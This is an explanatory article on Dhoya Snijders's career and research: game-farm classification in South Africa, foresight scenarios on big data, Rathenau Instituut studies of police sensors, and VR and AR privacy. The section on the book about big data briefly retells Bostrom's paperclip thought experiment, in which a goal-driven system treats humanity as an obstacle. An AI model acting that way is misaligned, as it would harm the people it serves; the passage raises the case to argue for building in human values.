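# Dhoya Snijders: career and research at the Rathenau Instituut

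## Education, doctoral research and the move to technology assessment

Dhoya Snijders is a Dutch researcher who studies the effects of information technology on society. He is best known for his work at the Rathenau Instituut, a public research institute in The Hague that advises the Dutch parliament on science and technology. An undated profile, Media & Learning's *Dr Dhoya Snijders*, lists his subjects there as surveillance technology, the ethics of virtual and augmented reality, and social questions about radioactive waste. He came to these subjects after studying political philosophy, completing a doctorate on South African game farms, advising on government computing and working for some years at a foresight foundation.

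### The Rathenau Instituut and technology assessment

The Dutch Minister of Education and Sciences set up the institute in 1986 as the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, on the advice of a commission under Gerhart Wolfgang Rathenau. It took his name in 1994, a few years after his death, according to MDWiki's *Rathenau Institute*. The education ministry still funds it, according to *Evaluering av Rathenau-instituttet* (2018) by Dialogic, a consultancy that helped evaluate the institute in 2017. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences has administrative responsibility for it. *The dutch Rathenau Instituut*, a page by EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies, describes a staff of just over fifty who mostly work in small teams and include social scientists, physicists, biologists, engineers, philosophers and lawyers. The institute draws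 up a new work programme every two years. It consults an advisory council with members from academia, business, politics and journalism, and then its board chooses the themes, leaving some room for current events, according to EPTA.

Technology assessment is research into the likely social effects of a technology, meant to inform political decisions and public debate. A ministerial decree gives the Rathenau Instituut the task of supporting both, as the German parliament's own assessment office explained in TAB-Brief's *Das niederländische Rathenau Instituut* (2012). Researchers preferably start before a technology is in wide use. They establish what it can do and what the law already allows, identify the people who stand to gain or lose, and ask them what they think. For example, the institute's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2019*, describes how it prepared a national dialogue on altering the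 heritable DNA of embryos by asking what is allowed now, what is possible, who benefits, who pays, what remains uncertain, and what views people hold. The answers go to members of parliament, ministries, provinces and mayors. The institute also takes positions of its own, and in 2018 it called for a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be monitored.

### Studies and advisory work

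Snijders, born in Lelystad in 1981 to a Dutch father and an Irish mother, first studied culture, organisation and management at VU University Amsterdam. As he recounts in his dissertation, *Shifting Species in South Africa* (2015), he spent half a year in Pretoria in 2005 studying affirmative action on the South African labour market. The resulting thesis, "Making haste slowly", won his department's award. In 2007 he completed a second master's degree, in political philosophy, at the University of Amsterdam, with distinction. His thesis there, "Much would have more", dealt with property rights and principles for distributing and redistributing wealth, and he returned to both subjects in his doctorate.

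He worked as a part-time journalist and as a junior researcher at VU University before he began that doctorate. By the time he finished it, he was a policy adviser in The Hague and was completing a postgraduate degree in public information management at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Media & Learning describes his job in these years as consultancy on digital transformation. Snijders wrote in *Data is macht* (2017), discussed below, that he had advised on national and international government projects involving both information technology and policy.

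### The dissertation: who owns a wild animal?

Snijders defended his doctoral thesis, *Shifting Species in South Africa*, at VU University on 10 February 2015. Halleh Ghorashi was his promotor, the professor formally responsible for a Dutch doctorate, and Marja Spierenburg and Harry Wels were his co-promotors. Wels had already supervised Snijders's stay in Pretoria. Africaserver's public notice of the defence, *promotie* (2015), lists the same date and names.

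The dissertation concerns the spread of game ranching in South Africa. Since the 1990s many landowners had replaced cattle and crops with game, and earned their money from safari tourism, hunting, meat or the breeding and sale of animals. Snijders asked how the state officially classifies wildlife and what social consequences follow. Under South African law, domesticated animals have owners and fall under the Department of Agriculture, while wild animals fall under Environmental Affairs and traditionally belonged to nobody. Further labels, such as "endangered", "invasive" or "damage causing", help determine whether someone may hunt an animal, fence it in, move it or sell it. A representative of the game ranchers told Snijders that a breeder of sable antelope cannot survive if the species is put on a government list next year and sales stop.

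For the fieldwork, Snijders consulted 135 people between February 2008 and March 2011, recorded 62 interviews and visited 15 farms in the Eastern Cape, ten for hunting and five for ecotourism. His visits lasted from one day to two weeks. He combined ethnography, which relies on long and close observation, with argumentative discourse analysis, in which the researcher examines who says what to whom and how the wording of a policy shifts power. In Pretoria he followed the Wildlife Forum, a quarterly meeting of government departments and the wildlife industry, through 2009 and 2010, and interviewed participants before and after the sessions. In the Eastern Cape he completed a two-week course for professional hunters with some twenty future hunters and game farmers, to learn their vocabulary and win their trust. He needed that trust because he found his farms through referrals from one contact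 to the next. He acknowledged that critics fault this technique for bias but argued that he had no other way to gain access.

His historical chapters trace a recurring bargain in which landowners supported conservation rules and the state exempted them from those same rules. Owners who backed the game laws of 1886, for instance, could hunt without a licence and sell the animals on their land. Around 1965 the Cape Province renewed the arrangement and explicitly barred black Africans from hunting, trading and owning wild animals. Some of the exclusion was indirect. The authorities recognised the gun as the only humane way to hunt and barred Africans from owning guns, so an African hunter was almost by definition a poacher. The national Game Theft Act of 1991 gave owners who put up a fence 2.4 metres high full property rights over the wild animals inside it. The democratic government that took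 office in 1994 wanted to redistribute land but left the apartheid-era conservation rules largely unchanged.

Few landowners named these laws when Snijders asked why they had switched to game. They talked about money. The record price for a sable antelope was 7,000 rand in 1987, and in 2012 a buyer paid 12.2 million. (These are top prices at auction and say little about what an ordinary game farm earns.) When he pressed further, other motives came up:

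- **Land reform.** The state had to buy land at market prices, and game farms cost far more than conventional ones, so they mostly stayed out of its reach.
- **Security.** In a countryside with much violent crime, a game farm gives its owner a legal reason for high fences, armed patrols and a stock of weapons.
- **Labour.** Hunting farms in particular need fewer workers per hectare, and the presence of dangerous animals is an argument against letting workers live on the land, as many in rural South Africa traditionally did.

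The Wildlife Forum was supposed to bring all interested parties together. Snijders found that it had become an industry forum, in which an established group decided who could join. Scientists, animal welfare organisations and trade unions were mostly not members. Raising racial inequality or working conditions could get an applicant rejected, although members discussed these matters among themselves. The hunting industry therefore had a privileged say in how the state classified the animals the industry sold.

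Game farming mainly benefits people who already own a lot of land. The law requires strong fences and enough space for the animals to count as wild, which rules out small farmers. The ranchers' own union estimated that only two percent of the sector was non-white. The industry's defenders answer that game farms bring jobs, training and tourists to remote regions, damage the soil less than livestock does, and keep species alive because they are worth money. Snijders did not dismiss this, and he agreed with earlier researchers that reserves bring both fortune and misfortune. But he cited the anthropologist Jim Igoe, who had found that local people tend to receive training, a slow and uncertain benefit, while they lose access to natural resources immediately. Igoe's evidence came from public land, and Snijders wanted to know about private farms.

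His material on that point is uneven. It is strong on owners, officials and lobbyists, whom he chose because anthropologists had studied the poor far more often than the powerful. He relied on colleagues for material on evicted or dismissed farm workers, since his dissertation was one of three linked projects and another covered the people living on the farms. He also studied only fifteen farms in one part of one province, so his material cannot show how many people lost work or a home nationwide. He could, however, document well how a change of category on paper moved property and influence towards landowners.

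### Foresight work at STT

In 2015 Snijders became a researcher and project leader at the Netherlands Study Centre for Technology Trends (STT), a foundation in The Hague that engineers set up in 1968 and that government and companies fund. It publishes studies that look decades ahead. His biographical note from this period describes his doctorate as research into government classifications and their social consequences, without mentioning the animals. That description is fair, and it explains his change of subject, because a data profile is also a classification. Snijders pointed out that data analyses already affected whom airport staff searched, who got a discount and who received a job offer.

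His first publication for the foundation, *Nationale Toekomstmonitor 2016* (Snijders, 2016), surveyed more than a thousand Dutch people about technology and the future. Over 80 percent of them expected technology to play a more dominant role in society within 25 years. He also edited a larger project, *Data is macht* ("Data is power", 2017), about big data, the practice of combining very large and varied data sets and searching them for patterns. More than 150 experts and other interested people contributed through interviews, focus groups and workshops. *Playful future thinking* (STT, 2016) describes a role-playing session in which participants imagined the launch in 2036 of a learning system called Datamore, and one of them, playing a journalist, wrote the news report. Thirteen authors, including a neural network called Emma AI, also supplied short essays on the future.

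The book centres on the scenario method. The researcher chooses two major uncertainties, draws them as crossing axes and works out a possible future for each of the four quadrants. These stories are not forecasts, and Snijders told readers to use them now in arguments about policy rather than put the book away and check it in twenty years.

He drew two such grids. The first, based on the work of the futurist Jim Dator, sorts futures by whether the use of data grows or shrinks and whether the change is gradual or abrupt. The four outcomes are continued growth, a transformed society, slow decline and collapse. Snijders observed that there were many books about growth but almost none about decline, so he looked for reasons why the use of data might shrink. He found physical limits to ever smaller chips, unforeseen scientific problems, and a public that turns against the technology after a few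 disasters. His discussion of transformation covered the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would do so faster and faster. He retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of a system that is instructed to make as many paperclips as possible and ends up treating humanity as an obstacle. He concluded that designers must build in human values, because such a system is unlikely to develop them by itself.

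The second grid is about power, and gave the book its title. One axis runs from collecting data for profit to collecting it for the community, and the other from central to distributed control. Snijders adapted the grid from work by Vasilis Kostakis and Michel Bauwens on peer-to-peer platforms, and wrote a short story for each quadrant.

In "Life as a Service", companies hold the data. Mascha owns hardly anything because a firm supplies and replaces her clothes and furniture based on her profile. She wants a promotion, so she pays to rehearse the conversation four times with a holographic copy of her boss. In "Brave new world", the state is in charge. Paul is driving to a date when a system called Prophet classifies him as a risk based on his heartbeat and driving style, and takes over the car. Accidents and violence have become rare, and a government matching service has chosen his partner.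 Commenting on this scenario, Snijders asked whether Rosa Parks could still have protested if the system had corrected her before she boarded the bus.

In the other two stories, control is spread among citizens. Sharon and Lani, in "A pleasant profile", live off small payments for the use of their personal data, which they keep in digital vaults. Their financial software advises against divorce because their joint profile is worth more. "Ubuntu", named after the African philosophy, follows Jin, a refugee from China who writes free software for a cooperative movement. Members who contribute enough work get every service for free, and Jin's only complaint is that the technology is somewhat outdated.

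The conclusions favour decentralised models, although the grid itself looks neutral. Snijders placed most existing uses of big data in the commercial, centralised quarter. He then listed the advantages of decentralised models, among them transparency, diversity and more say for individuals, and gave little space to their drawbacks. Those that do appear are Jin's outdated tools and the philosopher Byung-Chul Han's objection that a market in personal data puts a price on everything. This was not an obvious outcome, since the steering group included managers from IBM, Dell EMC, Cisco and T-Mobile alongside Amsterdam's ombudsman. Like any set of scenarios, these carry no probabilities, and the workshops drew on people already active or interested in the field. The scenarios are most useful for showing what choices there are about ownership.

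More generally, he advised modesty, because even thousands of data points about a person can lead to a wrong conclusion. He said people should keep the freedom to make their own choices whatever the data suggest. He also thought the Netherlands could use the tension between Silicon Valley's methods and European fundamental rights as a starting point for its own data systems.

A second book, *Het eeuwige leren. Over leren, technologie en de toekomst* (*Long Live Learning*), followed in 2018. It is number 88 in the list of the foundation's publications in *Bioprinters, grondstofrotondes en brainternet?* (den Hartog – de Wilde). Snijders had written in 2017 that he was studying its subject, how technology could change the way people learn.

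### Joining the institute

He moved to the Rathenau Instituut in 2018 or the first half of 2019. The earliest firm evidence of him there is a presentation that, according to the institute, he gave in Oslo on 11 June 2019 at a conference of RELINK, a European project in which it was a partner. He spoke about the Internet of Things, the network of everyday devices that collect and exchange data. The project studied how households could enjoy the convenience and still control what happens to their information. He is also named as a co-author of a second edition of the survey, van der Duin, Snijders and Lodder (2019), in *Nationale Toekomstmonitor 2019*. The credits place Patrick van der Duin at STT and Paul Lodder at Tilburg University but list no employer for Snijders, which fits a recent departure from the foundation.

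## Citizens and police sensors

By the first half of 2019 Snijders was leading a study for the Dutch national police on sensors, devices that record people or their surroundings, such as surveillance cameras, body cameras and number-plate readers. The police wanted to know what the public considers possible, acceptable and desirable when officers use such devices. *Burgers en sensoren* (Snijders, Biesiot and colleagues, 2019) sets out eight rules in response. A notice to the security sector, HSD Foundation's *Citizens and Sensors* (2019), shows that the report was out by 23 September 2019. *Citizens and sensors* (Snijders, Biesiot and colleagues, 2020) presents the same study in English. Snijders's co-authors were Marijn Biesiot, Geert Munnichs and Rinie van Est.

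### Preparatory work

The project began in 2018 with two articles that do not name Snijders as an author. The first, *Eyes and Ears Everywhere* (Biesiot, Jacquemard and van Est, 2018), surveys the sensors already in use. Citizens and companies owned about 1.5 million security cameras, municipalities had just over 3,000 in the streets, and the police had 500 to 1,000. These figures come from a 2016 atlas and leave out smartphones and some 250,000 dashboard cameras. Because private owners had far more cameras than the police, the police asked them to register their cameras so that detectives could quickly find footage shot near a crime. Owners had registered around 200,000. Citizens also film one another and the police.

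In *Hoe kijken burgers naar het gebruik van sensordata voor leefbaarheid en veiligheid?* (2018), Biesiot, de Bakker and colleagues collected earlier findings on public attitudes. Because recent Dutch research was scarce, they relied on SurPRISE, a project that surveyed about 2,000 people in nine other European countries between 2012 and 2015. They divided the factors that might shape a person's opinion into those related to the citizen and those related to the sensor. The citizen factors are personal traits, general attitudes and immediate surroundings. The sensor factors are the technology, the people who use it and their purpose, and the wider laws and institutions.

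### How the study worked

The team first spoke to two experts who develop and introduce sensors. It then interviewed six people who use them: a constable with a body camera, a police intelligence specialist, an Amsterdam traffic manager, the head of a project in Eindhoven's nightlife district, a supermarket founder and a vlogger who films pickpockets. The team used these interviews for context and based its findings on six focus groups of eight people each. It left out the results of a pilot group and ran no survey of its own.

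The research agency Kantar Public helped recruit participants and moderate the two-hour sessions. People with and without higher education sat in separate groups, because the researchers expected them to discuss the subject differently. The recruiters also looked for people from both cities and villages, and from both richer and poorer neighbourhoods, criteria that the institute chose with the police. Participants did not know the subject when they arrived. Under the script, the moderator told them only in the closing remarks that the police had requested the study and that police staff had watched from the next room.

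The moderator showed short texts on a screen and read them aloud. They belonged to three scenarios:

- "More mobile" was about cameras that people carry or share. In one scene, residents of a burglary-prone part of Amersfoort receive money for security cameras, and the police may watch the images live at agreed hours of the night.
- "Smarter" covered software that recognises faces, first at Schiphol Airport and then in a shopping street, and software that looks for suspicious behaviour.
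- "More elaborate" combined many sensors in one place. Participants discussed a shop without cashiers and a city with phone trackers, people-counting cameras, lampposts that listen for quarrels, and software that scans social media.

Each of the six groups discussed the third scenario and one of the other two. The moderator asked participants what they thought of each scenario, what its advantages and disadvantages were, and at what point it became acceptable or unacceptable. The moderator then changed one element, for example by replacing the police with a private security firm, and asked why that made a difference. Most participants had no objection to the police watching the Amersfoort cameras under certain conditions, but most disliked the idea of a firm doing it.

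### Danger and setting

Few participants were for or against a device as such. Snijders and colleagues arranged the answers on a grid with three levels of safety and three settings: private, quiet public and crowded public. The answer was roughly "yes, provided that" in very unsafe situations and crowded public places, and "no, unless" in homes and in quiet places that felt safe or only slightly unsafe.

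This grid contains quotations, and the accompanying text refers to "most" or "several" participants without giving percentages. The researchers do cite figures from an older study, Koops and Vedder (2001), in which 70 percent of respondents thought equipment such as cameras permissible against serious crime and fewer than half thought so for minor offences.

A police body camera illustrates how the grid works. Suppose an officer records a fight in a packed nightlife street. The place is crowded and unsafe, and hardly any participants objected to an officer filming them in the street. Their main condition was that officers should not decide for themselves when to switch the camera on or off, since the footage might then show only part of what happened. Now suppose the same officer follows a passer-by to a front door in a quiet street. Nothing dangerous is happening and the camera is close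 to someone's home. One participant objected to exactly this, and the answer becomes "no, unless". Danger can still make sensors acceptable near a home. One participant, whose house burglars had entered three times, favoured sensors to protect it.

Participants also discussed body cameras on pizza couriers, and nobody in any group approved. This case is less clear because it changes more than the setting. A courier belongs to no official body, is not trained for the responsibility and works for a business with commercial interests, and participants gave all three as reasons for objecting.

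The grid is hard to reconcile with an earlier result from SurPRISE, in which the level of threat that people perceived had no significant effect on whether they accepted surveillance technology. Snijders and colleagues list this result in their literature review but do not return to it when they compare their findings with earlier research. The two results may be compatible, since a general sense of threat differs from a judgement about one street at night. But 48 people are too few to settle this, so the link between danger and acceptance still needs a larger test.

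### What Snijders said himself

Snijders had mentioned the pizza couriers before the report came out, in an interview with Security Management, a Dutch trade magazine. Speaking as project leader, he said that people increasingly live in "a kind of sensor society". His main example was a car insurance policy from the ANWB, the Dutch motoring club. A sensor in the car tracks how the customer drives. Careful drivers get a discount, and the club can cancel a reckless driver's policy. Snijders said that many people accept this from an insurer but might think differently if the police used the same technology.

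Choice probably explains the apparent contradiction with the focus groups, where participants trusted the police far more than companies. Drivers sign up for the policy, and participants pointed out that nobody has to carry a shop loyalty card either, but pedestrians cannot opt out of a camera above a shopping street.

Snijders said that many applications were still experiments, so he saw no pressing social problem yet, only a grey area that might cause trouble later. He thought sensing might need specific rules. He also advised collecting as little sensitive data as possible and being as open as possible, though he presented this as a summary of what citizens wanted. He asked who owns the data, a question he had already put at the centre of *Data is macht*.

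### The eight rules

The researchers developed the rules by listing every factor that mattered in the literature or the focus groups, turning each into an instruction and grouping the results. They wrote the rules for the police but found that participants wanted other authorities, companies and fellow citizens to follow them too.

1. Use sensors in a way that inspires trust. Trust in the police makes people more willing to accept police sensors, and a loss of trust in the sensors damages trust in the police.
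2. Inform the public clearly. Many people do not know what sensors do or why the police use them, and participants understood more as they talked. In quiet or private places, the police should also discuss with the public whether to use sensors at all.
3. Build in privacy from the start. Participants wanted the police to collect little, make data anonymous, protect it from hackers and delete it in time. They feared that someone would later find new uses for it.
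4. Do not let sensors replace officers. Participants worried that the cost would shrink the force and that police work would move behind screens, while they valued contact with officers in the street.
5. Be innovative and effective. Criminals use new technology as well, and people see it as a waste of tax money if the police collect data and then fail to act on it.
6. Do not discriminate. Some participants thought machines fairer than officers. Others feared that the programming would send the police back to the same people and groups again and again.
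7. Limit security sensors to unsafe situations and crowded public places. People who feel watched change their behaviour, and many would rather put up with some litter or a short burst of noise.
8. Apply the same rules when working with others. People suspect companies of putting profit first and fear that cooperation will harm privacy and openness.

The rules can conflict. For instance, an innovative force will want more data, but building in privacy means collecting less. Snijders and colleagues acknowledged that the underlying values can clash but did not rank the rules, leaving the police to find a balance in consultation with the public.

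### From acceptance to permission

The researchers moved directly from opinions to rules. Because these factors matter to the public, they wrote, "we assume that the police must take them into account". This demand is modest and hard to fault. Rule 7 goes further because it specifies where the police should use sensors, and the evidence for that is thin.

The researchers warned that the groups did not reflect the Dutch population and that the results were not representative. However, their own summary describes what "the Dutch public" thinks. The Rathenau Instituut's news release, *Dutch citizens set conditions for the use of sensors by the police*, and the headline of Security Management's *Nederlanders vinden sensoren belangrijk voor veiligheid* also presented the result as the view of the Dutch in general.

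Focus groups are good at bringing out people's reasons, and these also showed how easily opinions change. Some participants approved of separate sensors in public places, then rejected them when the moderator presented them together as part of a smart city. If acceptance depends on how much people have just heard, it is a weak basis for installing permanent cameras.

A larger sample would not solve the problem of rights, because people find it easier to accept a burden that falls on someone else. In SurPRISE, people accepted surveillance more readily when it targeted specific others, such as suspects. One participant in the Dutch groups would let the police use every means against Amsterdam's 600 most wanted offenders, and thought they had only themselves to blame for losing their privacy.

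The report and the second preparatory article both describe a police trial in Roermond, a town with a large outlet centre. In 2017, police there received 456 reports of pickpocketing and 383 of shoplifting. In July 2018 they began testing a system in which cameras read the number plates of approaching cars and software compares each car with a profile of travelling thieves. Biesiot and colleagues wrote that, under the plan, a Romanian plate might add ten points to a car's score, and four people in a white rental car would add more. Above a certain score, the system alerts the police, who may stop the car and question the passengers.

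During three months of testing, the system produced eight to fifteen alerts a day. Reported thefts in 2017 averaged just over two a day, so many alerts probably concerned people who had stolen nothing, although unreported thefts would narrow the gap. The police intelligence specialist told the institute that the data replaced gut feeling and that officers wanted as few false alarms as possible. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation, objected that people become suspects in advance because they fit certain criteria. Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg, asked whether the police could catch pickpockets without collecting data on every passer-by.

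Rule 7 allows sensors in places like a crowded shopping centre with a theft problem, but rule 6, on discrimination, is a reason not to use them there. The focus groups could not resolve this conflict because their participants lived in the Netherlands, while the profile was aimed largely at visitors from Eastern Europe.

Public approval or disapproval does not by itself determine whether police sensing is lawful. According to a 2015 policy document in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications, the police can base sensing for criminal investigations on their general powers only if it infringes citizens' fundamental rights to a limited degree. Courts can review this afterwards in a criminal case. The researchers likewise told the police to obey privacy law in every case and regarded equal treatment as a right.

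### The response

In a foreword to the report, Ido Nap, who managed the police sensing programme and sat on the study's advisory committee, promised that the police would take the rules into account when developing new applications. He also warned that what is acceptable is not always sensible. The police had requested the study, and Nap's promise included no dates or checks.

Two months after publication, the police discussed the Roermond project at an ethics session. ECP's *Begeleidingsethiek bij de politie* (2020) describes the method, which focuses more on how to use a technology well in a concrete case than on whether to allow it. Under Rule 2, the police should first ask the public whether to allow it, at least in quiet and private places.

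Some of the same issues were still open years later, when Janny Knol was chief of police. The WARP, an advisory council to the police, concluded that citizens' fundamental rights were not sufficiently protected when the police use AI (Security Management, *Adviesraad grondrechten burgers onvoldoende beschermd bij gebruik AI in politiewerk*, undated). The council wanted a committee to evaluate the law on police data, openness about AI by default, and clear conditions for working with private companies. It also advised the police to state publicly that they do not aim to predict individuals' criminal behaviour. Knol thanked the council for its advice.

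## Virtual and augmented reality

In 2019 and 2020, Snijders also led the writing of two reports on devices that people wear or carry. A virtual reality (VR) headset blocks out the surroundings and shows an entirely computer-generated world. Augmented reality (AR) adds virtual images, sounds or information to the physical world through smart glasses or a phone. The institute groups VR and AR with voice technology under the name "immersive technology".

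### What a headset collects

In *Verantwoord virtueel* (2019), Snijders, Sophie Horsman, Linda Kool and Rinie van Est examined the risks consumers face when they use VR for games, pornography, self-help therapy and social media.

A headset has to measure its user to work, because the computer must redraw the scene whenever the head turns. A delay of more than a few milliseconds can spoil the illusion and often causes nausea. Sensors track how the head nods, turns and tilts. More advanced models also track the head's position in the room, and hand-held controllers track the hands. In 2019, a few headsets also tracked the eyes, partly to save computing power, since the picture only has to be sharp where the user is looking. Some also measured brain signals.

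Snijders and colleagues described a loop in which the system measures the user, builds a profile, adapts the virtual world to it and then measures the reaction. The movement data form a "kinematic fingerprint", a profile distinctive enough to identify a person. Smart cameras in the street could also identify people outside VR if someone loaded such profiles into them. The privacy policy of Oculus, Facebook's headset company, already allowed it to use data on physical movements for marketing and to share them with Facebook.

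Dutch privacy law in principle forbids processing biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour) to identify a person, except for authentication or security. But headset makers collect head movements for another reason, to render the image, and can learn from the same data what holds a user's attention. The researchers therefore wanted clear rules on which of these data companies may store and share.

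### Risks to body, mind and company

The team searched seven databases for publications from 2010 to 2019 that combined "virtual reality" with words such as "ethics" or "moral", and kept 34 of the 65 articles it found. In these it identified twenty issues in four groups: physical and mental risks, social risks, abuse of power, and legal risks.

The physical and mental risks include addiction and losing touch with one's own body or with familiar surroundings. In a study by Bailey and Bailenson, children swam with orcas in VR and later remembered having really done so. A few people reported spending 24, 48 or 168 hours in VR without a break. The philosophers Madary and Metzinger expected such users to develop symptoms like those of depersonalisation disorder, in which people feel detached from their own body. According to a footnote, however, an artist who spent 48 hours in VR and a man who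 spent a week there reported no nausea, headache or sore eyes. Two volunteers are weak evidence, and nobody had yet done the long-term studies that could settle the question.

Harassment is the best documented of the social risks. The makers of the game QuiVR gave players a "personal bubble" to keep others at a distance. After a journalist described how another player's floating hand had still groped her, the makers enlarged the bubble so that hands could no longer reach a player's body. The evidence on violence is weaker. A 2001 meta-analysis found that violent video games lead to more aggressive thoughts and feelings in children and young adults, but no study had established that violent VR games make people behave aggressively. Bailenson nevertheless suggested that players should fire a virtual gun by jerking the elbow, so that they do not practise pulling a trigger. Several game developers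 objected that such proposals limited their creative freedom.

Abuse of power mostly means influencing users without their noticing. A company could program a virtual character to smile when one idea comes up and frown at another, and use eye tracking to check whether this works. An advertisement could show users a copy of themselves with the product. Insurers might infer an illness from someone's behaviour in VR and change that person's policy.

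A search for articles on ethics mainly finds authors who see a problem. The resulting list is useful for showing what could go wrong, but not how often it does. Snijders and colleagues acknowledged that too little was known about the risks, yet they stated firmly that VR by its nature has biomedical effects, even when nobody intends them.

### Four measures, and a leaflet in the box

They proposed four measures:

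1. Start a national and international debate on the ethics of VR, like those already under way about AI and social media.
2. Set rules. The government should clarify what privacy and consumer law mean for VR, regulate the sharing of biometric data and watch for abuse of market power.
3. Inform and protect consumers, for instance with a leaflet like the one that comes with medicine. VR games carried the same kind of age rating as films, and many manufacturers advised a minimum age of 12 or 13.
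4. Do more research on long-term effects, following users over time as researchers do with new medicines.

The most far-reaching idea was that the law might have to treat VR partly as a biomedical technology, though the researchers left open how far this should go. They had a good reason to raise it, because companies were avoiding the slow and expensive testing that medical products require by selling simple versions of therapy programs directly to consumers. However, Swedish researchers had found that some of these self-help programs reduced stress or the fear of public speaking, and strict testing would have delayed those too. The leaflet also has a practical problem, because it is supposed to list known side effects and nobody knew them, which is why the fourth measure was necessary. The leaflet could still have told buyers straight away what data the headset collects.

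### The mass market that was about to arrive

Much of the urgency came from the expectation that VR would soon spread. Snijders and colleagues cited an estimate by the data company Statista that the market would be worth more than 200 billion dollars in 2022, and investors who thought headsets would become a mass product like the smartphone. They also cited journalists who expected VR to remain a niche, and the consultancy Gartner, which thought the technology needed another five to ten years to mature. They themselves saw a good chance of a mass breakthrough in the coming years. The summary of the English edition, *Responsible VR* (Snijders, Horsman and colleagues, 2020), was less cautious and described VR as "about to become popular with the general public".

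Headsets have not become nearly as common as smartphones. The Dutch report itself contained reasons for doubt. In 1993 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, had predicted that within five years one in ten people would wear a headset on public transport, but a long period of little investment followed. About 5 percent of Dutch consumers had a headset at home in early 2018, and users paid little or nothing for content. Another forecast in the report put the VR games industry's income at 8.2 billion dollars in 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast total of 200 billion for 2022, because games were one of the two largest markets for VR.

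The slower spread of the technology weakens the case for urgency and makes a shared virtual world controlled by a few companies a more distant worry. It does not help players who are harassed or change what data headsets collect from their owners.

### How AR maps people and places

AR already had a mass audience because it runs on phones. In the Netherlands, Instagram had 5.6 million users and Snapchat 2.7 million, and both offer filters that change a face on the screen. Snijders, Eef Masson, Serf Doesborgh, the artist Roos Groothuizen and Rinie van Est studied this technology in *Nep echt* (roughly "Fake real", 2020) through interviews, 41 academic publications and a game.

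An AR system has to locate objects before it can attach virtual content to them. Microsoft's HoloLens headset has four cameras that record the surroundings, two infrared cameras that follow the wearer's eyes, and a seventh camera that measures depth by timing reflected light. Software collects points in the room and links them into a spatial model. Satellite positioning and motion sensors then establish where the user is and which way the device points. If the system is online, it can add search history, a calendar or other people's profiles. It can also compare a face or an object with thousands of stored photographs. Finally, it draws the virtual layer and keeps adjusting it as the user moves.

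The main difference from VR is that the cameras inevitably record bystanders too. Someone who buys a headset can at least read the conditions, but a passer-by may not notice that a person's glasses are recording. Some commercial products could recognise people from more than fifteen metres away.

AR proved useful for quite mundane jobs at work. The shipping company Jumbo Maritime used to send two engineers to a ship for two days to mark on the deck where workers should weld the fastenings for heavy cargo. With a HoloLens, a crew member could see the drawing on the deck and trace the lines in a few hours. Warehouse workers wore smart glasses that showed them which product to fetch. One worker preferred them to a hand scanner, which hurt his arm. But the glasses also record steps and routes, and managers can use these data to rearrange the shelves or to judge the staff.

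### Pokémon GO in Kijkduin

The clearest example of a social effect occurred in Kijkduin, a seaside district of The Hague, in the summer of 2016. Pokémon GO, a game by the American company Niantic, uses a phone's location to show virtual creatures on a digital map. Players walk to the creatures and catch them on their screens. "Lure modules" attract rare ones, and Kijkduin had an unusually large number of them. Soon thousands of players a day came to one square.

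At first the city was pleased. Local businesses earned money, and a councillor, Rachid Guernaoui, unveiled a sign welcoming visitors to the Pokémon capital of the Netherlands. But residents complained about litter, noise and people urinating in public, and players ran through protected dunes. The municipality added toilets, bins, cleaners and enforcement staff. Eventually it hired a law firm to demand changes, and Niantic removed the creatures from the nature area.

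Niantic earned money from the crowds that its game attracted. It sold lures to players and locations to companies, which paid for each visit much as advertisers pay Google for each click. Snijders and colleagues cited McDonald's in Japan as one such company. They did not show that anyone in Kijkduin had paid to attract players, so the case is better evidence of the nuisance than of the business model.

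Their account relies on an interview with Guernaoui, the mayor's letters to the council and press reports. The researchers did not interview residents or Niantic, but the course of events is well supported. AR's contribution is less clear, because the players were following a map with rewards on it, and a game without virtual images in the camera view could have filled the same square. Kijkduin mainly shows how much power a company has when it can decide where to put rewards.

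A 2019 experiment by Miller and colleagues is better evidence that the images themselves affect behaviour. Participants avoided a chair on which they had just seen a virtual person sitting.

Ten art students played Groothuizen's own game, Mirror Worlds, which did not use AR, for twenty minutes in The Hague's central station. They photographed things that the other players then had to find. As they became more absorbed, they came closer to travellers and hardly noticed that their running and shouting might annoy anyone. Afterwards, most said that photographing a stranger's face without permission went too far, but that shoes or a back were acceptable. Ten students do not represent the public, but the test shows how quickly players can forget ordinary manners during a game.

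### Who controls the virtual layer

In practice, the company that runs the platform decides what appears, where it appears and what it costs. In 2020 Facebook was working on a full-scale digital copy of the world, and Niantic was building a platform on which other developers could use the whole planet as a game board. Homeowners could not keep AR advertisements off the front of their houses. Google had patented a way to track what a person wearing smart glasses looks at, and the law did not clearly give the wearer exclusive rights to such data. Snijders had already raised this question of ownership in *Data is macht*.

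Snijders and colleagues concluded that it would be irresponsible to leave these decisions entirely to the market, because AR also affects people who do not use it. They drew up eleven design rules. Under the first, companies, citizens, researchers and social organisations would build the mixed environment together, with the government taking the lead. Three rules on data would protect users' privacy and non-users' anonymity, and clarify who owns what. Four rules on influence cover health, the dignified and fair use of AR to extend human abilities, freedom of thought, and fair power relations. The last three would give people control over their physical and virtual identity, keep public spaces public, and require the government to consider how to arrange the new environment.

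Most of the matching government actions are requests to investigate or clarify something. The justice ministry, for example, should explain what the right to bodily integrity means when someone can alter another person's appearance. The only action that would stop anything is for the Netherlands to suspend the use of AR in public space to identify people by their biometric features until the European Union has rules.

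One of Groothuizen's drawings of the year 2026 shows a register for people who do not want others to alter them in AR, modelled on the Dutch register for refusing sales calls. Others show city zones where AR games are allowed or forbidden, with signs that explain the reason. The legal scholar McClure had already proposed a similar register for places. Such a register would need every platform to cooperate, and Niantic had acted in Kijkduin only under legal pressure.

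### The correction of April 2022

On 20 April 2022 the institute replaced the report on telling fake from real with a corrected version. The original had described, in three places, an algorithm that could filter unwanted elements out of the street view, such as homeless people or the spots where they sleep. A note in the new version admits that no such algorithm exists, or at least not yet, and that the authors had not realised the story was fake news.

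The definition of AR and the rules on privacy, health and ownership do not depend on the story. The introductory chapter used the algorithm as an example of "diminished reality", in which a system hides part of the surroundings instead of adding to them. Researchers have studied diminished reality, and earphones that suppress noise do the same with sound.

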